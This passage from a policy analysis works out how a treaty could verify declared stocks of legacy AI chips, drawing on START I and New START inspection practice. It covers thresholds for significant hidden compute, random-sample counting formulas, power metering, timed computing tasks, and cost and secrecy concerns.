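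The United States would need a new law to declare its own chips, because none of these measures registers chips that stay in the country. Starting would be easier for it than for most states, because a reporting duty on five companies would cover most of the American stock. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their accounts already list equipment as assets, and an auditor could compare those entries with the serial numbers the companies declared.

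## How large an undeclared stock would matter

Any declaration of a million chips will be wrong by some amount, so the parties need to decide in advance how large an error would defeat the treaty's purpose. START I's negotiators had to make a similar judgement when they let each side remove warheads from its missiles, because crews could put them back.

### Warheads taken off and put back

Article III of the START I Treaty let each side lower the number of warheads attributed to its existing types of missile, by no more than 1,250 in total at any one time. The United States could do this for the Minuteman III and up to two other types. Cutting all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of the 1,250. The Soviet Union had tested its SS-N-18 submarine missile with seven warheads but listed it at three, so each deployed SS-N-18 used four warheads of its allowance.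 The 224 it had deployed in September 1990 used 896.

Missile types other than the Minuteman III could lose no more than 500 warheads in total, and no missile could drop more than four below its warhead number at signature. Owners also had to keep land-based missiles of the same type at separate bases if they had different warhead numbers, so inspectors could tell the number from the base.

A missile's warheads sit on a platform at its front. If a crew removes some warheads but keeps the platform, it can later refill the empty places. START I therefore required the owner to destroy and replace the platform on every Minuteman III it reduced, and on any other missile that lost more than two warheads. Other reduced missiles could keep the old platform. On the American side, this left at most 500 warheads that crews could have put straight back on.

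New START dropped these restrictions. The Congressional Research Service describes the treaty's rules for converting and eliminating weapons as far less demanding than START I's. Each side could arrange its forces as it wished within the overall limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Since the treaty counted the warheads actually on board, either side could remove any number of them, store them and keep the platforms.

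That freedom became a concern when New START expired. The War Zone, a defence news site, reports that it is uncertain how long it would take, and what it would cost, to load more warheads on the 400 Minuteman III missiles now in American silos. At least some of the missiles would need new platforms first. Returning all 400 from one warhead to three would add 800 warheads, about half of the treaty's former limit. The Trident II can carry up to 14 warheads, depending on their type, but the US Navy has often loaded fewer.

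Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could load stored warheads "very rapidly", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. She wanted both sides to keep to the limits for another year to prevent this. In the administration's reply, recorded by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said Russia was grossly violating it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio pointed out that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) argued that the United States should adjust its own forces to Russia and China before accepting new limits.

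The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Russia's offer to keep to the limits did not include verification. The United States would therefore have had to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether Russia was reloading warheads. It might have missed a few dozen, but loading hundreds would have required heavy traffic between storage sites and bases. The same article quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would not change either side's ability to retaliate, but 800 might. A diversion is significant when it is large enough to change that ability.

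START I allowed up to 1,250 removed warheads against a limit of 6,000, or 21 per cent. The same share of the hypothetical state's fleet would be 130,000 H100-equivalents. That percentage suited two countries with thousands of warheads each, but it would be a poor rule for chips, because 130,000 H100s could train a very large model in a few months.

### What a hidden chip can do in 90 days

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, bases its threshold on the purpose of the limit. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also sets a deadline for inspectors to notice a loss, about a month for the most dangerous materials when unirradiated.

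For chips, the corresponding quantity is the number that could train a prohibited model before anyone noticed. Developers measure training in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The total is

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on useful work, averaged over the whole period. One H100, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, performs about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 35 per cent utilisation.

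Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 370 H100s could reach in 90 days. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025. Reaching that in 90 days would take about 186,000 H100s.

The peak speed is NVIDIA's rating for 16-bit arithmetic, which the draft treaty also uses to define an H100-equivalent. The 35 per cent is a judgement, but two training runs support it. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed while training its Llama 3 model on H100s, and said the system was doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, which gives roughly 35 to 40 per cent overall. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies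 about 30 per cent.

Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent in their calculation, which they call realistic but optimistic. They also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at twice the speed. Their draft counts every 8-bit operation in full. The 90 days match how often the draft requires states to update their chip registers, but hidden chips could easily run for longer.

| Assumptions | H100s for 10²⁴ FLOP | H100s for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
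|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 35% utilisation, 16-bit | 372 | 186,000 |
| 90 days, 50% utilisation, 16-bit | 260 | 130,000 |
| 90 days, 50% utilisation, 8-bit | 130 | 65,000 |
| One year, 35% utilisation, 16-bit | 92 | 46,000 |

The result varies about fourfold, and depends more on time than on any other single assumption. An inspectorate that expects to find hidden chips within three months can tolerate four times as many as one that needs a year. A better unit would be the chip-day, which is one H100 running for one day. Grok 4 would have taken about 17 million chip-days at 35 per cent utilisation.

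xAI has not published Grok 4's total, so any error in Epoch AI's estimate would cause a proportional error in the number of chips. The calculation also covers only the final training run. Developers use a great deal of computing power on experiments and failed attempts, which Epoch AI has estimated took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A secret project that had to discover its own methods would need many more chips than one that followed published methods.

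### The choice of threshold

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the number of operations used in training instead. They compare this with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their draft treaty requires monitoring of any training run above 10²² FLOP and prohibits further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when it takes effect.

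*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on AI and how to verify them. Four of the proposals contain numbers. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how many hidden H100s it would take to reach each limit in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation.

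| Line | H100s needed | Share of the 625,000 in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³, further training of existing models | 37 | 0.006% |
| 10²⁴, Scher and colleagues | 370 | 0.06% |
| 10²⁵, Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,700 | 0.6% |
| 5 × 10²⁶, estimate for Grok 4 | 186,000 | 30% |
| 10²⁷, Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 372,000 | 59% |

Counting a million chips will not reliably reveal that 37 H100s, or even 370, are missing. The draft's exemption for small clusters has a related problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which would be exempt from monitoring, could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. At that rate they would reach the limit on further training of existing models in 73 days. The same cluster would need two years to reach the higher limit on training new models from scratch, so the exemption works well there, but compliance with the lower limit would depend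 on trust.

Outside observers cannot be relied on to find an undeclared stock. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A building of that size usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers that look out of place on a small site. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

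Ten thousand H100s could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and about 10²⁶ in a year. Satellites could therefore give some help in verifying a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but very little for a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. Checking the lower limits would depend on sales records, informants and inspections.

Miotti and colleagues also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10¹⁹ operations a second (about 10,000 H100s at peak speed), and so does Aguirre, at 10²⁰ (about 101,000 H100s). With a speed cap, the parties don't have to argue about utilisation or the length of a run, but a party could still cheat by training a large model for longer on a slower cluster.

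### Old chips, slow links and scattered sites

Most legacy chips are much less useful to a cheat than an H100, because the same training run takes more of them and more power:

| Chip | FLOP per chip in 90 days | Chips for 10²⁴ | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ | Power of those chips for the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 372 | 186,000 | 130 MW |
| A100 | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 1,178 | 589,000 | 236 MW |
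| H20 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 2,483 | 1.24 million | 497 MW |

Even if the hypothetical state hid all its A100s and H20s, they could supply only about two-thirds of Grok 4's training compute in 90 days. Half a million H100s could supply more than twice the full amount in the same time, so inspectors should spend most of their effort on the H100s.

A state that also owned newer chips would rather hide those than its older ones. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips four years behind the newest would need about 6.6 times as much power for the same work, and the gap would keep growing, making them more conspicuous. The main danger of the legacy tier to a treaty may be that a state could pass off newer chips as legacy ones, rather than the computing power of the legacy chips themselves.

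A state that cheated would probably have to spread its chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider it likely that a state could hide clusters of about 5,000 chips each, many of them in existing data centres with spare power, and combine them over a network. The 46,000 H100s that could match Grok 4 in a year would fill nine or ten such sites.

Ordinary training needs very fast links because the chips must constantly exchange their results. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer before it compares results with the others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that this could allow training over connections as slow as a typical internet line. The projects it describes mostly tried to show that this was possible, not to get the best performance. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)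 across several continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but the leading models are much larger.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a training run of Grok 4's size on scattered chips joined by slow links, so any estimate of the efficiency lost at that scale is a guess. If half the work were wasted, the state would need twice as many chips, about 92,000 for a one-year run. Slow links therefore raise the significant diversion, but scattering the chips makes them harder to find. The difficulty of finding them probably matters more, because a state can make up a twofold loss by running longer, while a verifier who misses a site of 5,000 chips may never find it.

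All these numbers will shrink as software improves, which Epoch AI estimated happens roughly threefold a year. At that rate, 186,000 H100s would fall to about 7,000 after three years, which is below what satellites can find. Software can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design used in nearly all language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. They would ban much of the research behind these improvements. Without such a ban, a treaty would need inspections to become more frequent or more thorough each year to offer the same assurance.

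For the legacy tier, a sensible starting figure for significant diversion is about 45,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the declared fleet. That many chips could roughly match Grok 4's training compute in a year. The parties should expect to lower the figure to about 15,000 after one year and 5,000 after two. A lower starting figure would be safer, but inspectors are unlikely to be able to count a million chips that precisely. A treaty meant to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could not rely on counting old chips.

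### Hidden chips that run models

A hidden chip produces output every day, and its owner can keep that output even after inspectors find the chip. If they discover a secret cluster after a training run, the owner may already have copied the finished model onto a few disks elsewhere, and destroying the chips will not remove those copies. Warheads in storage do nothing until somebody puts them on missiles, so the owner can restore the old balance by removing any extra ones that inspectors find.

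The same chips can also run an existing model, which requires no prohibited training. Scher and colleagues deliberately do not restrict most of this use. Their plan is to prevent anyone from training a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. If such a model already existed, they write, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures.

By DeepSeek's own account, on one day in early 2025 it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to produce 168 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 93 million per chip. It sent each user about 20 tokens a second, so one chip could serve about 50 users at once. At that rate, 370 hidden H100s could produce 34 billion tokens a day in about 19,000 simultaneous conversations. The 45,000 chips in the starting figure could support more than two million conversations. The rates would be lower for a larger model.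 They would also be much lower for a few scattered chips, because DeepSeek achieved them by spreading the model over many servers.

The harm from running a model on undeclared chips would depend on what the model could do and how long the owner used it, so there is no natural threshold comparable to the completion of a training run. One copy helping programmers write software would hardly matter to a rival, but thousands of copies looking for weaknesses in the rival's computer networks, or doing AI research, could matter within weeks. The parties would have to base their estimate on the best models available when they signed, and might need to change the figure whenever a much better model appeared.

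The choice of unit also changes for running models, because memory bandwidth matters more there than arithmetic speed. Ten thousand hidden H20s would count as about 1,500 H100-equivalents by TPP, and as about 12,000 by memory bandwidth. An inspectorate concerned only with training could almost ignore them, but one concerned with secret use of existing models would have to look for them as carefully as for H100s. Models can also be run well at scattered sites, because separate copies need not communicate.

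### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that both technologies could cause irreversible catastrophes, but stresses that AI spreads much faster. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, while anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it.

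In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre liken AI to electricity. They argue that an agreement gets harder as more countries have to join it, and that governments would struggle even to agree on what counts as AI. The Cold War treaties could have complicated rules partly because only two governments had to accept them. The paper still includes limits on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify an agreement.

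A treaty that counts chips mostly avoids the problem of defining AI, because governments can agree on what a listed product such as the H100 is. Private ownership and civilian use are more serious problems, but nuclear verification has more experience with them than critics sometimes imply. The IAEA checks uranium and plutonium at power stations and fuel plants, many of them commercial. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists corporate activity and nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the likely similarities between nuclear and AI verification.

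Civilian nuclear inspection is also a better guide than START I to counting very large numbers of items. An error of 1 per cent is 60 warheads in a stock of 6,000, but 10,000 chips in a stock of a million, and some of that error will be accidental. In 1994 inspectors at a Japanese fuel plant faced a discrepancy of about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, because material had collected inside the equipment. None had been stolen, but the operator took a long time to account for it. Chips are easier to account for because each is a separate object that an inspector can tag.

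Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but weaker earlier ones did, mainly because inspectors concentrated on declared sites while states built undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection, and governments then strengthened the rules. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that can expand quickly, and a legacy tier could be such a system. But the conclusion depends on secure ways of checking what chips are doing, and Baker mainly has in mind mechanisms built into the newest chips, which offer much more than a forgeable H100 does.

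The strongest objection comes from a critic named Mueller, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, who says that AI computing is "just distributed computing". On this view, governments could control it only by controlling networked computers in general, which is unrealistic. The Folding@home project, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, offers a rough test of how much such a network could do. At its peak it had 280,000 graphics processors and was the first pool to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as much as 1,000 H100s. If such a pool could train a model at 35 per cent utilisation, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, but would need about 45 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Mueller's objection is therefore serious for a low threshold but weak for a high one, at least until better methods lower the high threshold.

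Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because we learn something from why a nuclear rule would fail for AI. START I's allowance for removed warheads is an example. Its percentage is useless for chips, but its requirement of a physical change before a large reduction counted would suit an H20 or any other chip whose capacity an owner might restore.

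Lamberth and Scharre add that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. This favours a legacy tier, since A100s lose value with each new generation, although states will be slower to give up their H100s. Fairness may be a bigger obstacle. According to one work in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China has far less computing power than the United States and could object to a ceiling set at existing stocks for the same reason. START I set equal ceilings for both sides, but equal ceilings on chips would require the United States to give up much more than China, or allow China to build up.

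## Counting by inspectors and by random sample

Agreeing that 45,000 missing chips would matter is of little use unless somebody can detect the loss. Under START I and New START, each side told the other what missiles it had and where, and inspectors visited a few of those places to check the lists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, both sides took their totals from satellites and exchanged data rather than from inspections. Inspectors confirmed individual entries and made it risky to file false ones.

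### How the treaties used inspectors

The parties to START I updated their data every six months, and the treaty allowed 12 kinds of on-site inspection. In the first months, inspectors could visit every declared site once to check the initial data. After that, each side had 15 visits a year to check the numbers and types of weapons at declared sites or to look at a few listed "suspect" sites. It had ten more to check the warheads on a missile, and three to sites declared closed. Visits triggered by an event, such as the destruction of a missile, had no quota.

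Warhead inspectors arrived at short notice and picked a missile, so the crew had little time to remove any extra warheads. The owner could cover the front of the missile, provided inspectors could still confirm that it carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it.

In a 2005 compliance report, the State Department complained that Russian warhead covers, and the way crews fitted them, had sometimes kept American inspectors from confirming the number of warheads. New START required a separate cover for each warhead, so inspectors could see how many there were.

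Inspectors carried simple equipment for radiation checks. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists a neutron detector, a measuring tape, a lamp, a calculator and manuals in English and Russian. Inspectors used the detector to test an owner's claim that a covered object was not nuclear.

START I also required a serial number, called a unique identifier, on each mobile missile, and New START extended this to every missile and heavy bomber it limited. The database listed which numbers belonged at which site, so a missile with an unlisted number would have shown that the owner was mixing hidden missiles with declared ones. Critics pointed out that Russia issued its own numbers, so the United States could not confirm that each belonged to only one missile. American negotiators were not very worried, since Russia was building only six or seven missiles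 a year.

At some factories, inspectors counted missiles as they came out. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that, under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. START I continued this practice for mobile missiles. A fence enclosed the plant, and any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to leave through one gate, past scales and measuring devices. One American inspector called the work "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile. The United States left Votkinsk in December 2009. Under New START, the owner instead had to send a notice at least 48 hours before a missile left the factory.

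New START also cut the short-notice visits from 28 a year to 18. Ten were "Type One" visits to operational bases, where inspectors could check the site's data and count the warheads on one missile in a single trip. Eight were "Type Two" visits to stored, converted or retired weapons and to closed sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 sites in Russia under New START, against 70 under START I in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan together, so visits per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51 a year. The Center quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American officer, as saying that there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility, which is true only if each Type One visit counts as two.

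### Nine years of visits and six without

The United States and Russia each carried out all 18 inspections they were allowed in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, and by May 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. The American air force also showed Russian inspectors its B-2A bomber and held an exhibition to prove that the B-1B could no longer carry nuclear weapons, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The State Department later put the total for both sides at 328 inspections. Nine full years at 36 a year would be 324, so the two governments must have used nearly every visit allowed.

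Ten random warhead inspections a year can expose large-scale cheating, because inspectors only have to find one overloaded missile. If a state had put extra warheads on 50 of its 500 missiles, the probability of finding at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, in the first year and about 96 per cent over three years. If the state had overloaded only five missiles, the probability would be about 10 per cent a year, but five missiles would hardly change the strategic balance.

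The visits stopped in March 2020 (Schneider 2026), and the two governments then argued over how to restart them. In August 2022 Russia blocked inspections of its sites, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, an American spokesman answered that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections. That November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission in Egypt.

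On 31 January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia for the first time of breaking New START, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Putin suspended Russia's participation three weeks later, and the United States then also stopped facilitating Russian inspections on American territory, as the U.S. State Department (2023) announced in June. New START had no inspections for almost six of its 15 years.

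Without inspections, the U.S. State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying at the end of 2024. The lack of inspections also kept it from confirming or ruling out its suspicion that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit that year, as Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* explains.

### Counting a hall of chips

No government has inspected another's AI chips under a treaty, so a procedure would have to be adapted from the rules for missiles. First, on a day chosen by the inspectors, the owner would stop moving legacy chips into, out of and between its declared sites, but could keep using them. Under START I, movement stopped at a base once inspectors had named it. Freezing a single hall would not be enough for chips, because a lorry could bring a thousand H100s from a neighbouring hall overnight to replace any that were missing.

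Inspectors would then count the racks and servers in each hall. At eight chips per server, a hall with 50,000 chips has about 6,250 servers, which a small team could count in a day or two. Next they would draw entries at random from the register, go to the slot where each chip should be, and watch the owner's technician slide out the server. They would check the visible features that identify the chip type and read the serial number from the hardware itself, since software on a suspect machine can report a false number.

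Inspectors would have to draw the sample from the register, because chips picked from the hall floor could never include a missing one. They would also check a smaller sample from the floor against the register to find chips that nobody had listed. Auditors check warehouses in both directions for the same reasons.

START I inspectors could skip spaces too small to hold a missile stage, but an H100 fits in a cupboard. Inspectors counting H100s would therefore need to search storerooms, spare-parts cages and repair benches, or have the owner seal them before the freeze. Tags and seals on servers they had already checked would save them from repeating the work on the next visit.

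The old complaint about Russian serial numbers matters more for chips, because a workshop can engrave the same number on two of them. A computer can search a million register entries for repeats in seconds, but an owner could list each number once and still hold two chips that carry it. A random sample is poor at finding such pairs. If 10,000 registered numbers each appeared on two chips, and inspectors read 8,064 chips out of a million, they would have a probability of about 0.0065 per cent of reading both chips of any given pair. Their chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 pairs would be slightly less than even.

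Copied serial numbers are much easier to detect if the register assigns each number to one slot in one server. A chip with a copied number would then have to sit either in a slot listed for another number, where a single reading would expose it, or in a slot missing from the register, which the server count or the floor sample might reveal. Inspectors should also compare lists across all sites and parties, since a state could copy numbers from chips that another state had scrapped.

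### How many chips to check

The number of chips to pick comes from a formula that nuclear inspectors also use to plan their samples:

n = N(1 − (1 − P)^(1/D))

N is the number of chips on the list, and D is how many of them are missing or false. P is the probability, chosen in advance, that inspectors will find at least one of the D chips. The result, n, is the number of chips they must check.

If inspectors check n chips out of N, any particular missing chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all D missing chips escape with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to 1 − P, the risk of failure the inspectors will accept, and solving for n gives the formula. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed, so the approximation errs in the inspectors' favour.

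If a site declares 50,000 chips, 500 of them are missing, and the required detection probability is 95 per cent, inspectors need to sample 50,000 × (1 − (1 − 0.95)^(1/500)) chips, which rounds up to 299. If they read 299 serial numbers and find every chip in its place, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 500 are missing.

For the state with a million declared chips, the answer depends almost entirely on how small a loss inspectors want to detect. The table uses the range set earlier for significant diversion, from 370 H100s for a small prohibited training run to 186,000 for one on the scale of Grok 4.

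| Missing chips | Share of a million | Checks for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 370 | 0.037% | 8,064 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 599 |
| 15,000 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 45,000 | 4.5% | 67 |
| 186,000 | 18.6% | 17 |

An exact calculation for the last row gives 15. Dividing three by the missing share gives the approximate number of checks, so detecting a loss of 1 per cent takes about 300 checks whether the fleet has 50,000 chips or a million. Raising the probability of detection to 99 per cent takes about half as many checks again, or 12,369 for the first row.

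American officials have argued before about how small a violation they need to detect. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax and wanted to catch smaller violations as well, because tolerating them was politically damaging. For the chip fleet, lowering the detection threshold from 45,000 missing chips to 370 would take 120 times as many checks.

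When a technician opens a server, the inspector can check eight chips at once, but this saves work only if the missing chips are scattered. A cheat who understood the method would empty whole servers. The 370 missing chips would then come from about 46 of the 125,000 servers, and inspectors would have to open about 7,900 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the 46. They should choose the sample size for that case and not rely on the extra readings to reduce it.

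Inspectors would have to make all 8,064 checks every quarter, or about 32,000 a year, to catch the loss of 370 chips within the 90 days that those chips would need for a prohibited training run. If they spread the 8,064 checks over a year, at about 2,000 a quarter, they would have only a 53 per cent chance of noticing the loss in any one quarter. At the 45,000 threshold they would need fewer than 300 checks a year, and that number would grow as better software lowered the threshold.

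The formula also treats one bad reading as proof, which is unrealistic for a register of a million chips. If half a per cent of the entries had innocent mistakes, 8,064 checks would turn up about 40. Inspectors would need a rule for resolving them, such as giving the owner two days to produce the chip from elsewhere on the same site. The freeze makes this possible because the chip should not have gone far. Innocent mistakes would also make thefts harder to detect, so a sample is not very useful unless the owner keeps the register accurate.

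### Chips on no list

A sample of declared chips, however large, cannot reveal chips that the owner never declared. If all 8,064 chips are in place, inspectors learn that the list is probably correct, but nothing about whether there is an unlisted warehouse. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. It cites South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons before inviting inspectors to confirm that nothing remained. The IAEA needed access "any time, anywhere" to reconstruct the programme's history.

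A state with a working weapons or AI programme is unlikely to grant that. START I granted a narrower right. Its inspectors could visit only the suspect sites named in its database, and those visits counted toward the same quota of 15. A state can demand a challenge inspection at a place it suspects, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have not done so when the suspect had a great power as its patron. They propose that unusual readings from monitoring systems trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

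Sampling declared halls makes hiding chips more expensive. An owner who cannot hide unlisted H100s in a declared hall has to find separate buildings, power, cooling and staff for them, and any listed chip found outside a declared site is evidence of a violation. The Congressional Research Service gives the same reason for inspecting missile bases. The Soviet Union might still have hidden missiles elsewhere, but that would have cost more and carried a greater risk of discovery.

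### Electricity and timed tasks

Measuring electricity use is the most obvious check that needs neither a trusted key nor an inspector at every rack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining power meters and other sensors that a verifier has vetted with records of the work each data centre did. Once re-runs of sample jobs had confirmed the records, the meters would show whether the declared work accounted for the electricity used. Any surplus would suggest that the owner had left out some work.

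The idea is attractive for a legacy tier because engineers could fit such meters around old chips. But Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to estimate the power that an efficiently run job should draw. They think owners could probably evade this monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart judge that distinguishing types of work by power use alone would probably be difficult against a determined state, but more feasible if the owner gave temporary access to its code.

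A power meter can reveal a large surplus of chips, but it cannot replace a random sample for catching a small shortage. If 500 chips were removed from a hall of 50,000 H100s, its load of about 35 megawatts would fall by 1 per cent, which ordinary changes in workload would hide. The owner could also plug in heaters to make up the difference. An extra 10,000 H100s running in the same hall would add 7 megawatts, which would be much easier to detect.

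Timed computing tasks could reveal missing chips without opening servers. A verifier would send a hall a different calculation for every declared chip at the same moment, each long enough to occupy an H100 fully for one minute, and time the replies. If some chips were missing, the others would have to run their calculations too. With 500 of 50,000 chips missing, the whole set would take about 60.6 seconds, and the 0.6-second delay would be too small to distinguish from normal variation between chips. With 10,000 missing, it would take 75 seconds.

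The verifier can check the answers with little computation if the tasks are multiplications of large matrices, which chips of this kind do well. A method published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s tests a product by multiplying it and the original matrices by the same random list of numbers and comparing the results. For matrices with 50,000 rows and columns, this takes about a seventeen-thousandth of the arithmetic of repeating the multiplication. The verifier has to allow for rounding errors, which are numerous when accelerators work at low precision.

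The verifier would also have to cut the hall off from outside networks during the test, or chips elsewhere could do the computation. Even then, a correct reply shows only that enough computing power is present, so a few hidden B200s could stand in for twice as many H100s that had been removed. The test is most useful between visits, as a warning that a large share of a hall's chips has been removed. Nobody appears to have published a trial of it on a large fleet of old chips.

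### Cost, secrecy and private buildings

Counting the chips would cost far less than buying them. If a team of two needs half an hour to open a server and check one chip, 8,064 checks take about 4,000 hours, or four weeks for 25 teams. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so 50 inspectors would earn at most $6.5 million a year. The hypothetical state's H100s alone cost around $16 billion. The larger burden on the owner would be the freeze, which would have to last until the sampling ended.

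According to the same comparison, an AI inspectorate would struggle to recruit because senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This is a serious problem for inspections that have to judge what a model can do, but a much smaller one for a legacy tier, where a good hardware technician could do most of the work.

Baker estimated in 2023 that the direct costs of inspecting large-scale AI training would be lower than, or roughly similar to, those states already accept for civilian nuclear inspections. His estimate covers visits to confirm that mechanisms built into chips are present and intact. Old chips have no mechanisms that a verifier can trust, so inspectors would have to visit more often, and his estimate is probably too low for these chips.

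Secrecy is the more likely reason for a state to refuse. An inspector in a data hall can see how many chips a company has, how it connects them and who supplies its network equipment. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Some arms-control practices could help. The owner's staff could handle the hardware, as missile crews did, and cover the network switches while the inspector looked at one server. They could shut that server down first to clear the chips' working memory.

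Most of the register can stay secret too. If the owner has filed a coded version of each entry, as described for the first declaration, inspectors can choose entries by number and the owner need reveal only those. A sample of 8,064 would disclose 0.8 per cent of a million entries. But inspectors could not find duplicates by comparing codes, because each code includes its own random number, so the same serial number would produce a different code each time. A neutral office could hold the serial numbers, without sites or suppliers, and search them for repeats.

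Data-centre locations may themselves be sensitive. Baker notes, however, that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. It would be hard to argue that the location of a data centre holding A100s needs more secrecy than that of a missile field, although companies might fear sabotage or theft more than armies do.

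Most AI chips belong to companies, unlike START I's sites, which mostly belonged to governments. The Hercules plant is a precedent for foreign inspectors at a private company's gate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors also go inside private chemical plants, though the American law that implements it requires the owner's consent or a warrant. A chip treaty would need similar legislation in each country. It would also have to deal with landlords, since companies often keep their servers in buildings that others own, and with cloud customers, whose contracts may forbid anyone to interrupt their work. The chip owner could meet most of these objections by moving a customer's job to another server before the inspector opened the chosen one, provided it did not also move the chips.

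### What comparisons between treaties add

Two recent studies look for patterns across many agreements. Both came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that used Uppsala University's arms control data, so their findings are best treated as preliminary.

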